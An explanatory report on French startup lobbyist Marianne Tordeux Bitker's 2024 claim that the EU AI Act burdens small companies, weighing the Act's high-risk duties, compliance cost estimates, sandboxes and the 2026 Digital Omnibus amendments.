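# Marianne Tordeux Bitker and France Digitale on the cost of the EU AI Act for startups

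## Who Marianne Tordeux Bitker is and what she said about the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and places duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. The duties grow with the harm a system could do. Marianne Tordeux Bitker, a French former lawyer, took part in the debate over the law as director of public affairs at France Digitale, an association of startups and investors. She accepted the law's purpose, but she and the association objected that it would burden small companies disproportionately and offer them too little relief, to the benefit of American and Chinese competitors.

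She held the public affairs post by April 2023, when a committee of France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) questioned her about the service economy, as CESE's *Marianne Tordeux-Bitker (France Digitale)* (2023) records. CESE is an advisory assembly in which trade unions, employers and associations draw up opinions for the French government and parliament. According to her profile on the council's website, CESE's *Marianne Tordeux Bitker*, she was also a member, appointed by France Digitale, from 2021 to 25 April 2026. She sat on the committee for the economy and finance and on a temporary committee on AI. She was also a rapporteur (a member who drafts a text for the assembly) for the council's 2023 report on the state of France and its opinion on AI.

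It is uncertain whether she still works for France Digitale. The moderator of a June 2025 panel, *Regulation vs. Attractivity*, introduced her as France Digitale's director of public affairs and a member of CESE. Her CESE profile still listed the France Digitale job in July 2026, but it may be out of date because she is no longer a member. In May 2026, the staff list in France Digitale's *Who are we?* included neither her nor anyone with her title. The association's chief executive, Maya Noël, now holds its CESE seat for the 2026 to 2031 term, as CESE's *Maya Noël* shows.

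France Digitale is an interest group for young companies and their investors. Thirty-three entrepreneurs and investors founded it on 2 July 2012, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. Its stated mission is to help European digital champions emerge, and its members elect a board of six entrepreneurs and six investors. Noël testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence on 16 April 2026. According to the minutes, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2026), she said the group had more than 2,000 member companies, all with their head offices in France or elsewhere in Europe, in fields from cloud computing to health. Venture capital funds are also members.

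Some of France Digitale's members compete with American technology companies, but others are their customers. Noël told the inquiry that French cloud hosts belong to the association, but that it cannot make other members buy from them. She said many startups choose foreign suppliers because the product fits their needs better or the supplier offers generous terms.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. ITnation's *The EU AI Act unpacked*, an introduction in a trade publication, sorts the uses into four levels of risk. The Act bans uses such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. AI in medical devices is high-risk and heavily regulated. Chatbots face lighter rules, mainly that people must know they are dealing with a machine, and the Act mostly does not regulate images in video games.

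Most of the work concerns high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to inspect, or because its use is on a list in the Act. The list covers eight areas, including recruitment, education and policing. Systems with a listed use are exempt if they pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task.

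Suppose that a startup sells software for ranking job applicants and a supermarket chain buys it. The startup is the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Nearly all the preparation falls on the startup:

- It has to run a risk management process for as long as the software is in use. It identifies what could go wrong (the ranking might put women lower, say), takes measures against it and tests whether they work.
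- The data it uses for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The startup has to look for biases in them.
- Before the first sale it writes technical documentation on the design, the data and the tests, which it then keeps up to date.
- The software must log events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it behaved.
- A person at the supermarket chain must be able to understand the output and to override or stop the system. That is partly a matter of design and partly of the instructions that the startup supplies.
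- Behind all this there has to be a quality management system, meaning written procedures for everything from design checks to the reporting of serious incidents.

The startup must also ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Providers of recruitment software do this assessment themselves. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices where existing law already requires it. The startup then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database.

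The supermarket chain has less to do. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell its workers that it is using the system.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that the largest models, those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce their risks and keep them secure.

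The AI Act took more than three years to make. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, according to a letter from the European Commission (2024) to the French National Assembly. Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). The member states voted on it in the Council in May. The process had involved thousands of proposed amendments, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act clears final vote*.

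Companies had time to comply after the Act entered into force. Just after Parliament's vote, Radel-Cormann (2024) explained in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that the rules would generally apply 24 months after entry into force, with an exception for the bans. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rest, including the duties for recruitment software, from August 2026. High-risk systems inside regulated products had until August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, has since postponed the high-risk duties.

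### The statement of March 2024

On 16 March 2024, Euronews published Tordeux Bitker's reaction to the parliamentary vote, under the headline *The EU passed the first AI law. Tech experts say it's 'bittersweet'*. "This decision has a bittersweet taste," she said. The headline attributes the word to several experts, but she is the only person in the article who uses it.

She briefly praised the Act, granting that it responds to a major challenge of transparency and ethics. But she said it also creates "substantial obligations for all companies using or developing artificial intelligence", "despite a few ...". (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and stay under set financial limits.) The only adjustment she mentioned was regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.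 She ended by saying she feared the Act would simply add "regulatory barriers that will benefit American and Chinese competition" and leave European AI champions with fewer chances to emerge. She used the first person plural here, so it is fair to read this as France Digitale's position as well as her own.

Other people in the same Euronews article saw the vote differently. Alex Combessie, chief executive of the French AI company Giskard, called it a relief and was confident that companies could put the checks into practice. Giskard is also a startup, but it makes tools for testing AI models, so it stands to gain when the law requires tests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought that the rules for the largest models were relatively weak and that the Act could not deal with the power of a few dominant technology firms. He and Tordeux Bitker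 were both worried about large companies pulling ahead. He wanted stricter rules for the biggest models and she wanted fewer obstacles for the small firms trying to catch up, two aims that are compatible, at least in principle.

### The argument behind it

The statement is only a few sentences long, and its argument can be broken into four premises: the duties are substantial, they burden small firms more than large ones, the relief for small firms doesn't make up the difference, and foreign competitors gain as a result. She supports some of these more openly than others.

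She says outright that the duties are substantial, which is hard to dispute for providers of high-risk systems. But the phrase "all companies using or developing" AI is too broad. A company whose product filters spam or recommends songs has hardly any new duties under the Act, and a deployer has far fewer than a provider. How much her premise matters to startups in general depends on how many of them build high-risk systems and how much compliance costs each of them.

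She implies, without quite saying, that the Act puts a greater burden on small firms, because special adjustments for startups would otherwise have no point. The usual argument is that compliance has fixed costs. A startup with ten customers has to write much the same technical documentation as a company with ten thousand, but has less revenue to pay for it. Writing it may also take engineers away from improving the product. The EU's legislators seem to have accepted some version of this argument, since they wrote relief for small companies into the law.

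She called that relief "a few adjustments" but did not say what would have been enough, so the premise is difficult to test against her own words. Only the association's more detailed demands show what it wanted instead.

The advantage to foreign competitors is the least obvious of the four steps. The Act binds every provider that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever its offices are, so any such advantage must come from something other than an exemption. A large foreign company might absorb the cost more easily than a startup, but so could a large European one. Location could also matter. An American or Chinese startup can grow in its home market first and meet the European rules once it can afford them, whereas a European startup will often have to meet them with its first customers. That would be a disadvantage even if compliance cost large and small firms the same share of their revenue.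 Tordeux Bitker did not say which of these explanations she had in mind, and she gave no example of a company that had lost business to a foreign competitor because of the Act.

### The CESE opinion of January 2025

None of this was a rejection of regulation. In June 2023, during the negotiations, France Digitale and other European startup and AI associations had already asked for a balance between protecting users and keeping startups able to compete, in their joint statement *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023). Ten months after the parliamentary vote, Meyer and Tordeux Bitker (2025) set out CESE's opinion on AI in a longer document, *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l'intérêt général* ("For an artificial intelligence in the service of the general interest"). The council adopted it on 14 January 2025 by 102 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions.

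The opinion calls for stricter rules than the Act's. It urges the EU to strengthen transparency requirements so that developers of AI models have to explain clearly how their algorithms reach decisions and document where their data come from and what biases they may contain. It also recommends that the AI Office, the Commission's centre of expertise on AI, run regular, independent and public audits. These changes would mean more work for startups. Other recommendations would add tasks for companies that adopt AI, including impact studies beforehand, consultation with employees or their representatives, and a training plan for each new system.

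Most of the opinion's proposals to help companies fall outside AI law. It calls for a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing of digital goods and services, more research money in the EU budget that begins in 2028, and institutional investors to share the risk of financing European innovation. It also recommends that the EU harmonise business law across its member states, provided this does not lower social, labour or environmental protection, and that the AI Office and the French authority use competition law against dominant firms to make room for smaller companies, especially European ones. Much of this is close to what France Digitale wants. Noël complained to the Assemblée nationale inquiry about open procurement markets, scarce private capital and the differences between national rules.

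The opinion does not necessarily show what Tordeux Bitker herself thinks. She drafted it with Erik Meyer for an assembly of unions, employers and associations with very different interests, and its recommendations are the council's. It does not establish that she personally wanted public audits of AI models. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that she was willing to put her name to a text that included them, which would be odd if she thought transparency rules were the Act's main flaw.

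The opinion also includes short recommendations from citizens who took part in the work. One of these concerns foreign competition, which she also feared. The citizens saw Europe facing American and Chinese dominance in AI, and they attributed Europe's difficulties to fragmented infrastructure, too little investment in research and delays in ambitious projects. They did not name regulation as a cause, but asked for it to be harmonised.

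## Which startups face the high-risk rules and what compliance costs them

How much a startup must do to comply depends mainly on whether its product is high-risk. France Digitale tried to narrow that category a year before Tordeux Bitker's statement. On 13 March 2023, it and other groups published a short paper, *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act*, which asked the EU to treat a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were high-risk. This was the coalition's position and not necessarily Tordeux Bitker's, though both contacts listed in the paper, Agata Hidalgo and Thomas Barreau, had France Digitale addresses.

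In the paper's example, from the justice sector, the associations argued that a search engine lawyers use to find court decisions poses much less risk than a virtual assistant that suggests to a judge how long a prison sentence should be. A lawyer can look elsewhere if the search engine misses a case, but someone may spend longer in prison if a judge relies on a bad suggestion. A rule based only on sector would treat the two products alike.

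### Where the final law draws the line

The final Act separates them too. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk through either product safety law or the list of uses in Annex III, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) sets out. The part of Annex III on justice covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. The sentencing assistant fits that description, but the search engine doesn't as long as its customers are law firms.

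If a court bought the same search engine, the provider might need the exemption in Article 6(3), for systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies in four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
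- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, give indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory work, so a tool that only searches files has a good argument for exemption from the high-risk rules. That argument would be weak if the tool also proposed how to decide a case.

The exemption does not apply to the product route, so the maker of an AI medical device cannot use it. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants does this, so it is high-risk however small the startup that sells it. Providers also have to judge for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. Under the 2024 text, they must document their reasoning and register the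 system, and an authority may later disagree with them.

The associations got what they wanted in their own example, but they may not have needed to ask for it. The Brussels think tank CEPS pointed out in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Commission's first draft already listed uses rather than sectors. In education, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not the rest of the sector. The bigger change between the draft and the final law was the exemption.

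The drafts' vague wording was a better reason to complain. The German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under the drafts and could not classify 40% of them, according to its *AI Act* (2023). Of ten legal tools, one was high-risk, four were low-risk and five were unclear. Nine of the ten tools for human resources were high-risk.

Some of that uncertainty remained after the negotiations. *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a later study by appliedAI's non-profit arm, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives two examples. Software that predicts when machines will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk for wind turbines, which can count as critical infrastructure. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it looks only at expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it considers the characteristics of individual employees. *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer,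 Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) found that classifying a system takes legal and technical expertise, as well as knowledge of the field in which it will be used. A startup without a lawyer may therefore have to pay for advice on classification even if it turns out to have few duties.

In May 2026, the European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, with worked examples, and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines may make it cheaper for startups to find out whether their systems are high-risk, but they do not change the law, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

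### How many startups build high-risk systems

In 2021, before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. It did not base this figure on a count of products on the market.

Startups gave a much higher figure the following year. For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), appliedAI and six other AI organisations asked 113 startups in six countries to classify their main product. According to ActuIA, about 33% said it was high-risk and another 15% or so were unsure, hence the survey's headline range of 33 to 50%. But the startups were classifying themselves under a draft of the Act, and about a third had not looked into it before the survey. Companies worried about the law may also have been more likely to answer, and the organisers were campaigning for changes to it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what startups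 feared than of how many the final law affects.

appliedAI's classification of 106 systems avoided the self-reporting. It found 18% to be high-risk, or up to 58% if every unclear case turned out that way. appliedAI thought most of them could end up in the lower class, judging from its discussions with the EU institutions. The sample consisted of illustrative uses in ordinary company departments and left out many specialised products. It also predates the exemption, as appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges.

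The best figure so far is from the institute's later study, which the Bavarian digital ministry funded. Its researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups, classified them with a language model and had people review the results. Of the 559 startups they could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

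The institute's conclusion that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German startups doesn't quite follow, because the Commission counted systems and the institute counted companies, classifying each by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and distributed at random, about a quarter of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). One company's products tend to resemble each other, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

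For the burden on startups, the share of companies matters more than the share of systems. The estimate of a quarter may be somewhat too high, since the researchers did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption. They also couldn't classify 69 of the 628 startups, so the share among all of them could be anywhere from 23 to 34%. France may also differ from Germany. Even so, the substantial obligations Tordeux Bitker described appear to fall on a large minority of AI startups, especially in health and recruitment.

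### What compliance might cost one company

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so the available cost figures are forecasts. The most detailed come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission paid for before it proposed the Act. The study estimated that a company with 50 staff would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product to market if it started without a quality management system, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had one.

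These figures exclude the income a company loses while it waits for a certificate, and legal advice, for which the researchers found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. But they include audits and outside reviews that many providers will not need. For the company with 50 staff, those audits and reviews come to roughly €60,000 to €88,000. A provider of recruitment software could avoid most of that because it assesses its own product.

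The Commission used a far lower figure. The study put the cost of five main requirements at about €29,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission took out accuracy and robustness, which it expected a competent company to ensure anyway, and human oversight, which it treated as a cost to the user. That left about €10,000, which it reduced to between €6,000 and €7,000 to allow for other work that companies already do. It added €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside review where necessary. It also presumed that companies facing an outside assessment already had a quality management system, one of the largest items in the study's estimate for a small company. For this reason, Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, warn against treating the two documents as one source. The study's figure is more realistic for a startup without a quality management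 system.

Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, a 2022 paper from the consultancy Intellera, show how much depends on the method. They modelled one company with 150 staff and €23.2 million in revenue, and got four very different answers:

| Method | Annual cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system for every €170,000 of revenue | about €4 million | 17.3% |
| One AI system for every €170,000 of research and development spending | €610,947 | 2.7% |
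| Software subscriptions, compliance work and assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from EU-funded digital innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The first method is implausible for most software companies. It divides revenue by the cost of developing one system, so a company that sells the same program to many customers is counted as having built about 136 systems. The third method is more sensible. It adds €146,400 for software, €138,000 for compliance work (4% of research and development spending) and €16,800 for assessment. But it leaves out risk management and one-off setup costs, and it assumes a company with 150 staff, which is much bigger than most startups.

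Startups themselves expect similar costs. Sixty-three of them answered the cost question in the *AI Act Impact Survey*, and half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000. A French startup could not give a figure: "We are 4 and do not have a quality referent." In 2025 Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 AI providers, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about the technical standards that will spell out the high-risk requirements. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that following them will probably cost SMEs about €200,000 a year or more. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, were behind that study, and both have an interest in lighter rules. The standards were also unfinished, so the companies could only guess at what they would have to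 do.

Several studies arrive at €200,000 to €300,000, but they are not fully independent. Intellera took its assessment cost and part of its software cost from the Commission's study. Figures can also grow as people reuse them. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the initial cost for a company with 50 staff at €320,000 to €600,000 in her March article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Her footnotes trace the lower figure to the 2021 study, where it was the top of the range. The higher figure matches the sum of three items in the German AI Association's 2025 study, including €300,000 that is an annual operating cost rather than an initial one. She then adds up to €150,000 a year in continuing costs.

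Her article contains one concrete case. A manufacturer developed a camera system to tell people from animals, because animals kept setting off its safety barriers at night and stopping production. The company looked at the Act's requirements and dropped the project. The article doesn't name the company or give any costs, so readers can't tell whether the Act alone made the project unprofitable.

### The 31 billion euro estimate

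In the best-known estimate, Mueller (2021) calculated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* that the Act would cost the whole economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

CEPS, which had helped write the Commission's study, replied that Mueller had misused its numbers. The study put compliance at 17% of the cost of an AI system, and Mueller had apparently applied this to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. He had also made no allowance for work that companies do anyway. CEPS was defending its own research, but the arithmetic supports it. The study's highest estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion if they include every AI system in Europe and deduct nothing for work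 that companies do anyway. If that work is deducted and 10% of systems are high-risk, the total falls to about €2.4 billion. With a high-risk share of 25%, it would be about €6 billion.

CEPS also disputed a claim that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. It thought Mueller had added the highest cost of a new quality management system, €330,000, to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. CEPS accepted that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs", but noted that a company that already had such a system would not pay the full amount. CEPS refuted the €31 billion figure but did not show that compliance is cheap for the startups that have to comply.

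### Why the same rules weigh more on a small company

The case that small companies suffer more rests on fixed costs. Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and let the other half rise with the number of staff. Their totals for 50 and 100 staff imply what a company with ten would pay:

| Staff | First-year cost, one product | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about €177,000 to €252,000 | about €17,700 to €25,200 |
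| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | about €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400 to €401,450 | about €2,600 to €4,000 |

The smallest company pays roughly six times as much per employee as the largest. The researchers calculated this ratio from a model rather than measuring it. They assumed the even split and took the underlying costs from one expert.

Suppose compliance costs €200,000 a year for both a startup with €1 million in revenue and a company with €100 million. That is 20% of the startup's revenue and 0.2% of the larger company's. The larger company may well pay more because it has a more complicated product and more staff to train, but even five times the cost would be only 1% of its revenue. Many startups have hardly any revenue and pay from investors' money instead. In the German study, the median startup in each risk class had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, so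 a first-year bill of €200,000 would take roughly 8 to 14% of that.

The Commission accepted in 2021 that the rules would in principle burden small suppliers more, but thought the difference was limited. Most of the work recurs with each new system, so a large company with twenty high-risk products has to do it twenty times. Its advantage is that it sells each product to more customers, and that advantage shrinks where suppliers build a separate system for each client. This argument is reasonable for documentation and testing, but less convincing for the quality management system, which a company sets up once and can then use for all its products. Renda and colleagues expected the gap between small and large companies to become very small in the long run as competition pushed prices down, though a startup with a year's money left may not benefit from that.

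None of this makes a small company's product safer. A startup with ten employees can sell its ranking software to a supermarket chain that receives tens of thousands of job applications, and a biased ranking harms those applicants just as much as one from a large supplier. The Commission similarly argued for keeping small companies within the rules because software lets them reach millions of people. Even the *AI Act Impact Survey* questioned whether exempting SMEs would help, because startups want to grow and would have to redo the work once they passed the threshold. The fixed-cost argument therefore better supports making the checks cheaper, or helping small companies pay for them, than letting those companies skip them.

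## Sandboxes and other relief for small companies

Tordeux Bitker's third premise is that the Act does too little to ease the burden on small companies. The only relief she named in March 2024 was the regulatory sandbox, which France Digitale has raised repeatedly since.

### How a company goes through a sandbox

A public authority runs each sandbox, and companies choose whether to apply. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and Future of Life Institute's *Article 58* reproduce the rules as amended in 2026. For the startup whose software ranks job applicants, they would work like this:

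1. The startup applies, alone or with a customer such as the supermarket chain. The authority must use fair and transparent criteria and answer within three months. SMEs pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs.
2. The startup and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, methods, timetable and conditions. If they want to test the software on real applicants, they also agree on safeguards.
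3. The startup develops and tests the software while the authority explains what the Act requires and looks out for risks. The data protection authority takes part too, because the software uses personal data. If the tests reveal a significant risk that nobody can reduce, the authority can stop them.
4. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the tests, their results and the lessons from them. If the startup asks, it also gets written proof of what it completed successfully.

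As long as the startup keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage the tests cause to other people.

The exit report is evidence that the software complies, but not proof. Regulators and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some products) must take it "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". The startup still has to carry out the conformity assessment and sign the declaration. Recruitment software has no outside assessment to speed up, so the startup mainly gains free advice and a document to show an inspector.

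Some evidence from finance suggests that sandboxes help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), companies that completed tests in the British financial regulator's sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and authorisation took 40% less time on average. But the regulator chose who took part, and companies good enough to get in might have raised more money anyway.

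### The five conditions of 2023

France Digitale and its allies also used their March 2023 paper, *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act*, to list five features that sandboxes should have. The law meets some of them better than others:

| What the associations wanted | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Permanent sandboxes, rather than one for each project | Every member state must have at least one, though each company's stay is temporary |
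| Authorities with technical and market expertise | States must give the authorities "sufficient resources"; Article 57 does not mention market expertise |
| A presumption of conformity for companies that complete the tests successfully | None; the exit report only counts in the company's favour |
| Clear and harmonised terms for entry, use and exit | The Commission must adopt common rules, and taking part has the same legal effect across the EU |
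| A design that suits startups' needs and resources | SMEs get priority and free entry, and the procedures must be simple |

The missing presumption of conformity is probably the most valuable item. It is a legal assumption that a system meets the requirements until someone shows otherwise. With it, the ranking startup could have left the sandbox fairly sure that it was allowed to sell its product.

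However, there are good reasons not to grant this presumption. A startup may change its software after the tests. Marcelin (2026) also warns in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that companies might seek out the least strict sandbox. If passing any sandbox created a presumption across the EU, one lenient authority could let a poor product into the whole EU market. But without the presumption, a sandbox reduces a startup's uncertainty much more than its workload.

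### The rest of the relief

Besides sandboxes, the 2024 Act lets SMEs simplify their technical documentation, using a form that the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. Article 62 also requires lower assessment fees for smaller companies. The lower fees help a startup making medical software, but not one that assesses its own product.

The Act also sets lower maximum fines for SMEs. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a startup with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. This is generous, but it doesn't reduce the cost of complying.

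The quality management system is one of the largest expenses in the cost studies, and the Act originally offered little relief from it. Only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could use a simplified version. A startup with 30 employees needed the full system, although the Act said it should be proportionate to the company's size. This narrow exemption is the best support for Tordeux Bitker's description of the relief as "a few adjustments".

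France Digitale and its allied associations had sounded more satisfied in June 2023, soon after Parliament settled its negotiating position. In a joint statement, they welcomed the progress on startups and SMEs but asked for more in the final negotiations.

Tordeux Bitker knew about more of the relief than she mentioned to Euronews. In February 2024, France Digitale published a compliance guide with the consultancy Wavestone and the law firm Gide, which lists her as a contributor. The guide describes ten steps for companies to follow for high-risk systems and explains the sandboxes and the lower fines.

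The guide describes a fictional company, TechInnovate, that develops a tool for preselecting job candidates. The project costs about €60,000, which pays for three data scientists, a project manager, two other experts and two days of a lawyer's time. This figure is well below most estimates for compliance alone, but it is an illustration and the guide does not break it down. TechInnovate tests its tool for bias in a sandbox but still goes through all the compliance steps. It then uses the CE mark to win customers' trust.

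A month before Tordeux Bitker warned of regulatory barriers, her association was telling companies that compliance was manageable and could even help them sell. The two messages are compatible, because companies had to prepare for the law whatever the association thought of it, and a manageable cost can still put a company at a disadvantage.

### What had arrived by late 2026

Much of the help came late. Toffaletti (2025) wrote in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that only Spain had a sandbox ready in May 2025, and that it was not fully tested. He is secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies. The Future of Life Institute described Denmark's sandbox as operational in the same month. The two accounts probably differ because Toffaletti put Denmark, France and Luxembourg in a separate group that planned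 to adapt existing sandboxes to the Act.

A year later, in May 2026, still one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for having one from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Commission's common rules were also unfinished. It consulted on a draft in December 2025, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) was still commenting on a draft in March.

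According to Marcelin, Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, which other companies can use. But if all 27 EU countries ran a sandbox of that size, they would have room for only 324 systems at a time. The appliedAI Institute's study found about 140 startups with high-risk uses in its German sample alone. Most startups will therefore have to comply without a sandbox.

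The delay in standards probably matters to more companies. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives any company following it a presumption of conformity. For the ranking startup, such a standard could turn a vague duty, such as using "sufficiently representative" data, into a list of things to do.

By October 2025 the European standards bodies had published 15 of the 45 planned standards, according to Toffaletti, and the Commission had published none. The second figure matters more because a standard creates the presumption only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards were still late in July 2026, and Parliament and the Council gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

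*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes how this affects small companies. The companies interviewed for the study thought that complying with a single standard would take at least 12 months, even with outside help. Until the standards exist, a company may have to pay for expert opinions instead. Small companies also have little influence on the standards, because they can rarely spare staff for the committees. Large firms, often American technology companies and consultancies, dominate the work.

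France was not ready in August 2026, although Alexandra Jouclard, a Paris lawyer, told the *Journal Spécial des Sociétés* that month that it was among the most advanced member states, along with Germany and Spain. A bill still had to divide the work among four French authorities, which cover consumer protection, media, data protection and banking. Jouclard said that even a company that wanted to comply might not know whom to ask or what to do first.

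### What France Digitale asked for next

On 3 October 2025, less than a year before the high-risk deadline, France Digitale (2025) submitted feedback on a planned European Innovation Act. It asked for sandboxes in every sector, free for startups and on the same terms across the EU. It also repeated its demand for a presumption of conformity and added a request for support after companies leave a sandbox.

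France Digitale also wanted each sandbox to list exactly which obligations participants are exempt from. This goes further than the AI Act, which protects participants from fines but does not exempt their finished products from any requirement.

Eleven days later, in *Digital Package and Omnibus* (2025), France Digitale commented on the Commission's plans to simplify digital law. It warned that simplification must not weaken or "indirectly" deregulate laws such as the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Both laws place their heaviest duties on very large online platforms, so an association of startups has an interest in keeping them strong. France Digitale did not name the AI Act in this warning, but for that law it asked for practical guidance, templates and standards well before the deadline.

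By 26 March 2026 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, which France Digitale called "generally beneficial" to startups. France Digitale wanted free and priority access to sandboxes, including some at EU level. It also asked for the high-risk duties to start on fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission had proposed to link the start of these duties to the publication of standards and other support, but France Digitale thought companies needed a date they could plan around.

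### What the Digital Omnibus granted

The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It sets the two dates that France Digitale had asked for, which give the listed uses, including recruitment, 16 more months and regulated products 12 more.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) also extends the simplified quality management system to all SMEs, so the startup with 30 employees can now use it. Small mid-caps, which have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff, may use the simplified documentation form. Growing startups therefore no longer lose that help when they pass the SME limits.

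France Digitale got less on other points:

- **EU-level sandbox:** The AI Office may set one up, with priority for smaller companies, but it covers only the systems that the Office itself supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large platforms. A startup that builds recruitment software on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.
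- **Registration:** The association supported ending the duty to register systems that have a listed use but qualify for the exemption. The Omnibus shortens the registration form but keeps the duty.
- **Staff training:** It had welcomed plans to drop the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must still take measures to support this, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
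- **Presumption of conformity:** The exit report has the same limited legal weight as before.

The legislators conceded part of the startups' case in the Omnibus, which states that delays in standards and national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". This supports Tordeux Bitker's complaint about the relief as companies experienced it between 2024 and 2026, although she made it before anyone could know how late the help would be. Her complaint applies less to the amended law, at least if the simplified forms turn out to save much work.

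Member states have since moved closer to the association's wider plan for sandboxes. On 4 December 2026 they agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are non-binding recommendations that cover cross-border sandboxes and a strategy for bringing a product to market after testing.

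### The case against delay and exemptions

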